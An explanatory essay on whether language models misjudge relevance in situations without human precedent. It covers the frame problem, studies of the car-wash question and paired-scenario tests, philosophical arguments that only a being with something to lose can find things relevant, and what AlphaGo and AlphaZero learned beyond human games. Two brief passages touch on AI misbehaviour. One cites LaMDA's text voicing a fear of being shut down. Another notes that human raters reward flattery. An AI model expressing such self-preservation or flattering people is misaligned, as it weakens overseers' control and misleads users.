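# Does a language model's borrowed sense of relevance fail where human precedent runs out?

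## How a language model gets its sense of what matters, and how precedent can run out

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then adjust so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. To do this well, it has to pick out what is relevant in a situation, that is, what bears on what should be noticed, thought or done. Its sense of relevance is borrowed because it comes from what people wrote, how they rated the model's answers and what they ask it to do, rather than from any need of its own.

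A language model's borrowed sense of what matters works where there is human precedent, meaning earlier experience or judgment of a case, recorded in a form that a system could learn from. Some philosophers hold that it must fail without such precedent, because only a being with something to lose can decide what matters there. Testing this claim requires first knowing what models borrow and in what ways a situation can lack precedent.

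### Which facts bear on the task

In February 2026 a man told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), which traces the question to his post on the social network Mastodon, reports that all four recommended walking. That answer is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

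Countless facts are true of that man's situation, including the day of the week, the price of petrol and the colour of the car. Almost none of them make a difference. The distance seems to, and it would if he were going out for coffee, but a fact he never mentioned settles the matter. The problem of relevance is to explain how people find that fact at once, without going through all the others.

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered a version of this, the frame problem, while trying to describe actions in formal logic. Suppose one rule states that painting a box changes its colour and another that moving it changes its position. These rules alone don't imply that a box painted blue is still blue after someone carries it into the garden, so the programmer has to add that moving a box doesn't change its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost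 M × N extra statements. Logicians have more or less solved that technical problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, but philosophers saw a wider problem of how to tell what is relevant. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard to make tea needs to recognise that it can now pour tea into the cup, whereas a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to recognise that the shelf is bare. Relevance depends on context, but to recognise the context the robot must already know which features are relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an endless regress. Jerry Fodor added that there is no way to limit in advance what could turn out to matter.

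### Text, ratings and requests

The wider frame problem arose for machines that worked from explicit lists of facts and hand-written rules. Nobody writes rules of relevance for a language model. If a physician asks one to cut the abstract of a drug trial from 300 words to 50, something in its training must determine which details it keeps.

Most of that comes from predicting the next word. Writers pick out what is worth telling a reader, and a program that predicts their text well has to track those choices. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give a small example. After "I have two cats", a writer will hardly go on with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a natural next sentence. The theory they tested treats a writer as someone who weighs information against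 effort:

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp( i(y | x, w) − c(y) )

Here y is the next sentence, x is the text before it, w stands for the writer's beliefs, i is the information that y gives the reader, and c is the effort of writing y. If people wrote like this, a good model's probabilities would contain a measure of what was worth saying.

People only partly avoid saying what already follows from the text. Merrill and colleagues used the probabilities of models up to Llama 2 to detect whether one sentence follows from another. On broad collections of sentence pairs, the test worked well above chance, but with its sign reversed. Sentences that followed from the preceding text were more likely to appear, while the theory predicted they would be less likely. Writers repeat themselves, often to explain. In six collections of text, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences already followed from the five sentences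 before them, while the theory allows at most a few in a hundred thousand. So a model that learns from real writers learns their habits of emphasis as well as their sense of what is informative.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) argue in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that people speak and write largely in ready-made patterns, such as stock phrases, usual sequences of ideas, and customary ways of describing a fear or a success. These patterns grow out of a shared life and guide what people say next, and even how they think and feel. Written text preserves the patterns in outline. A model extracts and recombines them, and the reader fills in the missing context. On this account, a model can produce relevant text without understanding it, because the patterns already reflect what made sense to people. Dreyfus had objected that the hard part was knowing which of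 millions of stored facts were relevant. Durt and colleagues grant that, in a practical sense, language models now seem to pick out what is relevant in many situations, though not in all.

Language models also pick up clichés and biases from text, since frequent associations outweigh rare ones. For example, Google's LaMDA produced text describing a "very deep fear" of being shut down, a line that films and novels have given computers for decades. Recombining texts can even create a bias that none of them contained. A written corpus also holds only part of what people do with language, separated from the activities in which they use it. This analysis is philosophical, with a few outputs of early models as illustration. It makes it plausible that a sense of relevance can be passed on through text, but leaves open how much of it is.

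After training a language model on text, developers show people several answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second program learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the program scores highly. The answers being compared are all passable as text, so the ratings can teach the model further preferences, such as that a summary for patients should be plain. They also teach it the raters' unstated tastes. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raters give too much weight to how an answer begins, and they favour flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting. Many of these tastes fall outside any criteria a developer would think to give raters. A rater without medical training could easily prefer a summary that reads smoothly to one that keeps the margin of error.

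The user's request then narrows what is relevant. If the user only writes "Summarise this trial", the model chooses what to include almost entirely by habit. The dose, the side effects and the size of the benefit become more important if the user says "I have to decide whether to change a prescription", just as the robot's task changed what mattered about the teacup. But users leave out what they take for granted, as the man with the dirty car did, and the model can then fill the gap only from what it learned earlier.

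*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had models from 2024 or earlier summarise 200 medical trial abstracts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, assuming that a model drops the least important information first. Even the 10-word summaries kept the condition being treated and the focus of the study, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Three physicians rated the statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, while the models' summaries implied a score of 2.5. When the researchers asked the models directly, the rating was 4.0, so asking a model what is important is a poor way to find out what it prioritises.

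Across the study's four kinds of document, what models kept correlated only weakly with what experts rated as important (average rank correlation 0.24). But the expert ratings were not a very reliable standard, because the experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.60 on meeting transcripts down to 0.16 on astrophysics, and what someone rates as important may differ from what they would put in a summary. Where even specialists disagree this much, it makes sense to follow the study's recommendation and tell the model what has priority.

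### Three ways to be without precedent

In a future settlement on Mars, a language model might assist the clinic's doctor. Suppose a settler breaks a wrist, and the fracture doesn't exactly match any earlier X-ray. Like nearly every patient's case, this is a novel instance, meaning a new case in a familiar domain, judged by a familiar standard of importance. The assistant can draw on the medical literature, which describes what a wrist is for and what a good repair looks like.

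Then a child grows up in the settlement, in little more than a third of Earth's gravity. Nobody has watched a skeleton develop in those conditions, so nobody has recorded which measurements are warning signs and which are harmless. The clinic is now in a novel domain, a setting whose objects, rules or goals are unfamiliar, though its goal is still a healthy child.

Someone eventually has to decide what "healthy" means for a child on Mars. Bones too weak for Earth might work perfectly well there. Years of treatment to bring them up to what is normal on Earth might waste a childhood, or might be the only way for the child ever to visit Earth. Nobody can decide which of these matters more from tables of bone density. This is a novel standard of importance, meaning a situation in which the measure of what matters is new or no longer applies.

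Whether a case has precedent depends on how it is described. A surgeon may see the child's first fracture as one more fracture, while a physiologist may see it as the first of its kind. We therefore have to ask whether each judgment the work requires has precedent, because asking this about the clinic as a whole is of little use.

### New to people and new to the model

Engineers call an input "out of distribution" when it is unlike the data used to train the system. This depends on the form in which a situation reaches the system, whereas human precedent depends on what people have lived through and judged, so a situation is often new in one sense but not the other.

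An experience can be new to humanity and still resemble what is in a model's training data. Durt and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large model, a survey question asking whether anything about life in the Covid pandemic had felt strange or unfamiliar. The output described anxiety, intrusive thoughts about the virus, and never having experienced anything like it. The pandemic had disrupted people's lives in unfamiliar ways, but existing phrases for dread and strangeness were enough to produce an answer that could pass for a participant's. Durt and colleagues did not test whether the answer identified what had mattered most to the people in the survey.

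People seldom write down the obvious. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that text overreports unusual events and leaves out trivial ones, so how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examined this reporting bias in models that combine text and images. Someone captioning a photograph of two pets writes "a cat and a dog", hardly ever "a cat left of a dog". The paper estimates that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, describe where one thing is in relation to another. Open-source models scored on average 54 points below humans on tests of position, counting, negation and time order, all of which are easy for people. More data and larger models did not close the gap, but captions from people explicitly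 told to mention such things helped.

Scale does repair some omissions. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked text models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models overcame a bias that smaller ones had amplified. This is compatible with the result from Kamath and colleagues, who point out that black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" have little in common visually. A model can recover what nobody writes down when it can assemble it from parts that people do write about.

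### What would count as a failure

Relevance fails when a model has a fact and could act on it, but the fact does not change what it does. A wrong answer in a new situation may instead be a mistake of knowledge, where the model lacks the fact, or a mistake of execution, where it gives the fact its proper weight but gets the arithmetic or the code wrong.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tried to distinguish cases where a model lacks knowledge from cases where it has the knowledge but does not use it. They wrote 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added figures that invite calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, identified the problem and declined in 54.8 per cent of cases. Such rates do not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers selected items that made models fail. For four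 models, they took the responses that mentioned the obstacle but went ahead anyway, and asked about the relevant fact on its own, without the task. More than 90 per cent of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and fail to apply it. For those responses that is nearly true by construction, since each had already mentioned the obstacle. The researchers did not repeat the questions where a response had never mentioned it. These made up between 29 and 60 per cent of all items for the four models, and some of those failures may be due to ignorance.

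Right answers can mislead too. "Drive" is the correct reply from a model whose answer depends on where the car must be, and equally from one that recommends driving whatever the errand. Li and colleagues therefore built 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a minimal edit, in one case "couch" against "lamp", so that an unstated constraint applies in one version and not in the other. Their measure is selectivity:

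S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is the probability that the model takes the action the constraint demands when the constraint applies, and p(R) is the probability that it takes the same action after the edit has removed the constraint. A model that ignores the constraint scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Claude Opus 4.6 practically never missed a constraint, but it also behaved as if one applied in 18 per cent of the cases where none did, and ended at 0.82. The ten models ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. Human raters reached 0.87, a flattering figure, because the same ratings had served to select the scenarios.

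Remedies also look less effective when tests use paired items. Wu and colleagues found that a standing instruction to check first whether a task is feasible helped models avoid many more traps. But every item in their test contained a trap, so a model could have improved by objecting to everything. When Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04.

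The claim about precedent also requires the failure to be more common where precedent is missing than in comparable cases where it exists. The car wash example does not show this, because people have taken cars to be washed for generations. Since a model can evidently misjudge relevance in familiar situations, a misjudgment in a new one is not by itself evidence that the newness caused it.

All of these tests also need an answer key. Li and colleagues got theirs by keeping only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed. Raters can usually agree about a novel instance, and in a novel domain researchers can often wait and see what works. With a novel standard of importance, the people who would write the key have not yet decided what is important. A model could apply the terrestrial bone tables to the child on Mars without error and still miss what matters, because the standard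 it inherited was at fault.

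## The argument that only a being with something to lose can decide what matters

A doctor treating the child on Mars can be wrong about which bones are strong enough, and so can a language model. But several philosophers and biologists think there is a deeper difference between the two. The doctor, unlike a language model, has a life that can go well or badly, and they think this is why anything matters to her at all.

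The argument has two conclusions. The constitutive claim is that nothing can be relevant to a system without stakes of its own, meaning things it can gain or lose, above all its continued existence. The competence claim is that such a system will misjudge what matters in unprecedented situations. Someone could accept the constitutive claim and still expect a machine to give excellent advice on Mars.

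### Why sugar matters to a bacterium

An organism stays alive, and remains the same organism, only by constantly replacing the matter it is made of, whereas a stone can last a million years without doing anything. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Weber and Varela (2002) quote at length in *Life after Kant*, regarded this exchange of matter, or metabolism, as the defining feature of life. Because an organism dies if the exchange stops, it needs things. Jonas traced all value back to this need and called mortality "the narrow door through which value" entered an indifferent universe.

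Weber and Varela combine this with autopoiesis, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for a system that continuously produces the parts that produce it. A cell's metabolism, for instance, builds the membrane that holds the metabolism together. To show how relevance arises, Weber and Varela describe a bacterium swimming towards sucrose. Sucrose has the same chemistry with or without bacteria, but it is food only because a bacterium can use it to keep itself going. Most of what happens around the bacterium makes no difference to its survival and so, on this account, has no meaning for it.

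Survival alone is a crude standard, since a slowly starving bacterium still meets it. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, an organism's capacity to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to turn back before reaching them. With adaptivity, conditions can be better or worse for an organism while it is still alive.

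People also care about many things that do not keep them alive. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain this by arguing that a person's habits sustain each other, much as the parts of a cell do, and form an identity that the person acts to preserve. A philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because being a good philosopher is part of who she is. They argue that language models neither produce nor sustain themselves, and that the measure of error used to train them comes entirely from outside.

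Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply similar reasoning to language. They see it as something people do together with something at risk, not something a collection of text could contain. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, describes care as the capacity through which people and projects matter to us at all. Rousse also quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

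### Small and large worlds

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) use a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage to explain why they think this matters for machines. In a small world, someone has already defined the possible situations, actions and goals. A lottery is a small world, because the tickets and prizes are fixed and anyone can calculate the odds. In a large world, nobody has defined these things, and the clues are scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. The man with the dirty car was in a large world, because the answer depended on something he had not thought to mention.

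Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm always operates in a small world, because someone has to specify its symbols, its operations and what counts as success. They write that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance. To calculate anything about a large world, you first have to decide what to include, and a program that tries to calculate what to include runs into the regress Dreyfus described. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms avoid this regress because organisms have their own goals, which arise from keeping themselves alive.

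This argument is most convincing for programs that work from hand-written rules. A language model also works with a fixed set of symbols, but so does anyone who types a message, and the alphabet doesn't limit what the message can be about. Jaeger (2023) replies in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that a model only picks up relations between symbols, and that these were already in its data, even if no human could have spotted them. But the dispute is about whether such relations are enough for good judgment in a new situation.

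### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps producing and maintaining itself.
2. Because it can fail at this, conditions can be better or worse for it.
3. Things are relevant to a system only through what they mean for goals that arise in this way.
4. A language model does not maintain itself, and its goals come from other people.
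5. So nothing is relevant to a language model. This is the constitutive claim.
6. In a large world, someone has to decide what is relevant before any calculation can start.
7. An algorithm cannot make that decision and has to rely on one that people have already made.
8. So where people have not made one, a language model will misjudge what matters. This is the competence claim.

The constitutive claim in step 5 follows from the first four steps, which are about life and what depends on it. The competence claim in step 8 rests on steps 6 and 7, which are about the limits of formal systems and do not mention mortality. Jaeger and colleagues connect the two claims by arguing that only a being with goals of its own can make the decisions that step 6 requires.

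Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the constitutive claim. In an abstract for the AISB-50 convention, Barrett finds it unclear whether Weber and Varela's notion of value does more than rule out what would destroy the organism, and argues that later work on adaptivity does not resolve this. Ruling out what is fatal would not be enough in the Mars case, where the doctor has to choose between two treatments and the child would survive either. Jonas himself thought survival was an inadequate measure of a life, because we also have to ask what survives.

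Supporters of the argument differ in how far they take it. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but think it is too early to tell whether they can operate as if they were. Jaeger goes further. He grants that algorithms may outperform people at specific tasks, but holds that they cannot deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems, set their own goals or use common sense.

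### Would a machine that doesn't care choose wrongly?

Suppose a faulty boiler fills a bedroom with carbon monoxide. The gas has no smell, and the urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide, so a person asleep in the room may never wake up. The sleeper, whose life is at risk, doesn't notice the gas, but the alarm on the wall goes off even though it has nothing to lose.

Defenders of the stakes argument can fairly point out that the alarm exists only because people who wanted to stay alive discovered the danger. This is why the competence claim is limited to cases without human precedent. But the example shows that having a stake in something is different from being able to detect it, so we need a reason to think that detection requires a stake where there is no precedent.

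Jaeger and colleagues say that the relevance of a feature depends on the organism's goals and on whether the situation helps or hinders them. If so, a model should be able to work out what helps or hinders a goal that someone else supplied. Suppose the doctor on Mars asks the model why the child has started to limp. The child's health is not the model's own, but the model can still measure the evidence against it. Fear of being switched off would give the model a stake, but it would make the clinic's power supply relevant, not the child's hip. Rousse makes the related point that human caring is morally neutral, and that drug cartels care about their operations just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does.

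Two arguments that having nothing at stake leads to bad choices are more promising. The first is that goals from other people are always incomplete. "Keep the child healthy" does not specify whether the child should be able to visit Earth one day. A doctor who lives in the settlement can draw on what she would want for her own children. A model can draw on a vast number of descriptions of what parents want, so the doctor would have an advantage only when something matters that nobody has yet described.

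The second is feedback, since an animal that chooses badly gets hungry or hurt even if nobody tells it it made a mistake. Barandiaran and Almendros think ChatGPT often repeats itself unproductively because it has no norms of its own and so cannot recognise failure unprompted. But they also note that models can often find their errors when someone asks them to look, and that developers now build this kind of checking into "reasoning" models. These models have no more to lose than earlier ones did. If training can supply the checking, a lack of stakes is not enough to explain why a model fails to check itself.

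The competence claim is also hard to test as Jaeger and colleagues state it. They write that algorithms cannot solve problems that their rules do not already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". Whenever a model succeeds, one can say that the solution was implicit in its data. In the paired scenarios of Li and colleagues, all ten models did clearly better than a model that ignores unstated constraints. If these scenarios count as ill-defined problems, Jaeger's claim that algorithms cannot deal with such problems is too strong. If they don't count because people have written about similar errands, we need to know in advance which problems would.

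Their formal argument does not provide this. They argue that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms recognise relevance, partly because nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to matter. They accept that an algorithm could approximate the process. Even if the argument is sound, it does not establish how good the approximation can get, or whether it will be worst in situations that people have never met.

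### Beetles on beer bottles

The strongest objection is that organisms with plenty to lose also misjudge new situations. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Female jewel beetles are large, brown and shiny, with dimpled wing cases. The bottles were also brown and shiny, with small bumps that reflected light in a similar way. The males stayed on the bottles even though they could not reproduce with them, and ants attacked one male as he did so.

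Biologists call this kind of mistake an ecological trap, although some reserve that term for bad choices of habitat and call the wider category an evolutionary trap. Animals rely on cues that led their ancestors to good outcomes. When the environment changes quickly, those cues can lead to bad outcomes, but the animals keep following them. Approaching large, brown, shiny, dimpled objects was a good way for a male jewel beetle to find a female until people started throwing bottles with the same features out of cars.

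The beetle goes wrong even though he has something to lose. He can waste his energy, miss his chance to reproduce and die. His sense of relevance is as borrowed as a language model's, because it comes from the experience of earlier beetles, which natural selection has preserved in his genes, and that experience did not include glass bottles.

Someone might object that mating serves reproduction, whereas the stakes argument is about an organism keeping itself alive. Sea turtle hatchlings are a better test, because their own survival depends on reaching the sea. They usually hatch at night and find the sea by crawling towards the brightest part of the low horizon, which on a dark beach is normally over the water. If there are street lights behind the beach, many crawl inland instead, where they die of exhaustion or dehydration or are run over.

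Jaeger and colleagues accept much of what this objection relies on. In their account, even a bacterium inherits expectations from ancestors that survived in comparable circumstances. These expectations can be wrong, because there is not always food where the sugar is most concentrated. They also say that bacteria acquired the ability to distinguish good from bad purely through trial and error over countless generations, which sounds a lot like training. Natural selection works through the survival of the organisms themselves, while developers adjust a model towards a target they have chosen. But both processes produce a sense of relevance that fits past conditions and may not fit new ones.

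Human feelings have a similar history. A strong appetite for sugar made sense when sweet food was scarce, but it is a poor guide in a supermarket. So a person's feelings may not point to what matters on Mars, where no human has ever lived.

### Learning within a lifetime

The reply to this objection is that organisms can go beyond what they inherit. Jaeger and colleagues describe how an organism can compare what it expected with what happened and correct its expectations. Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity helps explain why stakes would matter here, because an organism that detects that its own condition is getting worse has a signal that something is wrong, even when the cause is entirely new.

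A rat that gets sick after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that taste afterwards, even if no rat has encountered the food before. It doesn't need a precedent for each new food, because it can judge all of them by whether they make it sick. I think this is the best case for the view that having something to lose helps in situations without precedent.

However, being alive is not enough for this kind of learning. Jaeger and colleagues write that every living system can improve its expectations through experience, but later say that a bacterium can develop new ones only through natural selection. A hatchling may not survive its first mistake, and the beetle on the bottle may get no signal that it has made one, since the bottle still looks like a female.

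Feeling sick is also an inherited signal, and it works best for poisons that act quickly. Cigarettes can feel pleasant for decades before they kill someone. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer largely by comparing the medical histories of smokers and non-smokers, because nobody could feel the cancer developing in time. Learning lets an animal replace a misleading cue, but the animal still relies on inherited signals to judge how well it is doing. These signals cover many more situations than a preference for shiny brown objects does, but they fail when how good something feels doesn't match how good it is for the animal.

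A machine can also learn from consequences, as when a program runs code it has written, reads the error message and tries something else. The error counts as bad only because people want working code, so this does not refute the constitutive claim. But it shows that a system can correct itself in a new situation using a borrowed goal and feedback from the results. Defenders of the competence claim would need to show that vulnerability adds something that feedback alone does not. Some researchers have tried to test this by building networks that are themselves vulnerable.

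### Three explanations for the same mistake

Suppose the model on Mars keeps recommending a bone treatment that turns out to be useless. One explanation is that it has nothing to lose, so it had nothing to guide it once the medical literature no longer covered the case. Another is that it lacked a capability, such as the memory to follow the child's progress over several years or the reasoning to see what the measurements implied. Or it may have reasoned well from a standard of healthy bone, inherited from Earth, that no longer applied.

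These explanations make different predictions:

| What changes | Missing stakes | Missing capability | Limits of the inherited standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models improve but still have nothing to lose | Failures in unprecedented cases persist | Failures become rarer | Failures persist, because better models apply the old standard more reliably |
| Someone gives the model a suitable standard | This helps only in the cases that person foresaw | This helps little if the model cannot work out what follows from it | Most of the failures disappear |
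| People judge the same case with the same information | People do better because they have stakes | People do better only where they are more capable | People who learned the same standard make the same mistake |
| The system gets something to lose | Its judgment improves | Its judgment improves only if it also gets useful feedback | Its judgment improves only if the feedback leads it to revise the standard |

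The constitutive claim predicts none of these results. Even if a model judged every new case correctly, Weber and Varela could still maintain that nothing mattered to it.

Li and colleagues' results bear on the competence claim. None of the ten models they tested had anything at stake, yet some scored twice as high as others, so stakes cannot explain the difference. But their scenarios were mostly about everyday life, so the results tell us about failures to recognize what is relevant in ordinary situations, not about cases without precedent.

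Testing successive models on unprecedented cases is hard because a newer model has usually been trained on more text than an older one, and this may include discussions of the older one's mistakes. The car wash question is now a well-known trap, so a model that gets it right today might have learned the answer from what people wrote about it. If failures become rarer, it could be because the models are more capable or because human precedent now covers the test cases. To separate these explanations, researchers need situations that none of the models could have encountered in training.

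If failures persist as models improve, that does not establish that a lack of stakes causes them, since an outdated standard would also make them persist. In the Martian case, we could test this by giving the child's records to experienced doctors on Earth. If they recommend the same useless treatment, we don't need the model's lack of stakes to explain its mistake, because the doctors have something to lose and made the same mistake.

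## Go and chess: play beyond human precedent

Go is a good place to look for judgment without human precedent because players have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can check whether a move appears in earlier games. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

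In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players usually avoid this because it lets the opponent build a lot of secure territory along the side. Google Arts & Culture quotes a player as saying that "no experienced human player would ever have played it", and Google put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until this move changed his mind.

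### How a search can overrule a first impression

AlphaGo chose its moves by trying out continuations, but it could try only a tiny fraction of them. To decide where to look next, it gave each possible move a score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average expected result of the continuations the program has tried after move a. In the example below, 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. P(a) is the move's prior probability, meaning how likely the move seemed before any search. N is the number of continuations tried so far, n(a) is the number that began with a, and c is a constant the programmers choose. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that look promising at first, and it shrinks as the program tries them more. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

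DeepMind produced the prior, P, by training a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an online Go server, until it was good at predicting their next moves. P was therefore literally borrowed relevance, because it estimated how likely a strong player was to pick a move. The 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 came from this kind of prediction.

To see how a search can override such a low prior, suppose the program is comparing two moves. One is familiar, with a prior of 0.5 and a value that stays at 0.50 however often the program looks at it. The other is strange and has a prior of 0.0001, but it is slightly better, and the program will get a value of 0.55 when it looks. Until then, the program assumes 0.50 for the strange move as well. With c set to 1, the scores develop like this:

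| Tries so far | Tries of the strange move | Score of the familiar move | Score of the strange move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.501 |
| 5,001 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.554 |
| 10,001 | 5,001 | 0.510 | 0.550 |

The program first examines the strange move after about 5,000 tries, because the familiar move's prior is 5,000 times as high. From then on it keeps returning to the strange move, and after about 10,000 tries it has examined that move more often than the familiar one and would play it. A program that stopped after 4,000 tries would never examine the strange move. If the first evaluation had been 0.45, the second would come only after about a million tries. So overcoming a borrowed prior takes both a long search and an accurate evaluation.

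AlphaGo evaluated positions partly with a second network, which DeepMind trained on games the program had played against itself. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of move 37 from these games, and might never have learned it if they had happened to go differently. That seems right, since the human games contained so few moves of this kind. But AlphaGo's play against itself started from what it had learned from human games, so move 37 does not show what a program can do without them.

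Google also put the chance of Lee playing move 78 in the fourth game at 1 in 10,000, and Lee won that game. AlphaGo's search also had to select which of Lee's replies to examine, so a low prior may have kept the search from reaching the winning move sooner.

A new position alone doesn't explain why either move was unusual. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that by move 21, 99 per cent of opening sequences in professional games were unlike any earlier one in their records. By move 37, professionals are almost always in a position that nobody has seen before. This move 37 stood out because it went against the general advice that people had drawn from earlier games.

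### Learning without human games

In 2017 DeepMind trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. DeepMind gave it the rules and a way to tell who had won, and it began by playing at random against itself.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of training for KataGo, a later open-source program. A single network both proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program searches from each position, using the proposed moves as priors, and usually finds something better than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to suggest what the search found and to predict who won the game. The next search starts from these better suggestions, and the cycle repeats.

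The prior still records which moves seemed worth considering in the past, but it now comes from the program's own games. To keep AlphaGo Zero from settling too early on a few kinds of moves, DeepMind added random noise to its priors during training, so that it would sometimes try moves to which it had given very low priors.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same approach for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

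These results bear on the step in the stakes argument where an algorithm cannot decide what is relevant and has to rely on a decision people have already made. AlphaGo Zero learned that the corners of the board are worth occupying first without anyone deciding this for it, although people did decide that it should try to win and wrote the learning procedure. People gave KataGo more help, such as an input that marks stones an opponent can catch in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board.

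### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If AlphaZero learned on its own what matters in chess, it may have found ideas that people had missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These were positions where the program had learned something late in its training. For each one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and compared it with inferior lines from the same search. When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, so every line of play leaves a series of such lists. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v that separates the chosen line from the others:

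minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's list of numbers at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is the list for a worse line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries, and keeping it small removes unneeded details. If v measured how active a player's pieces are, the condition would mean the chosen plan makes them more active than the alternatives do. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

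This procedure produces many directions that mean little or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether an idea could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in 17,184 positions from human games, and again from patterns in the same number of positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept an idea only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

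Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then worked on puzzles based on the surviving ideas. They tried a first set, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a second set that used the same ideas in new positions. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44.

Each player solved only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so the smallest improvement was a single puzzle. The second set may have been easier, and no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles in between. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The study therefore gives modest evidence that the players learned these particular ideas, although their comments suggest they found some of them new and good.

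In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in front of his king. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack a point next to Black's position. Black pushed a pawn to drive the bishop away, and AlphaZero brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one line several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster understood the detour after studying the analysis.

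Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and people start with different expectations about which ideas are relevant in a position. Chess teachers tell beginners to control the centre, bring out their pieces and get the king to safety. AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity, and it readily switches play from one side of the board to the other. In one case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed a related one afterwards. The researchers attribute this to different priorities, since people tend to secure the king earlier than AlphaZero does.

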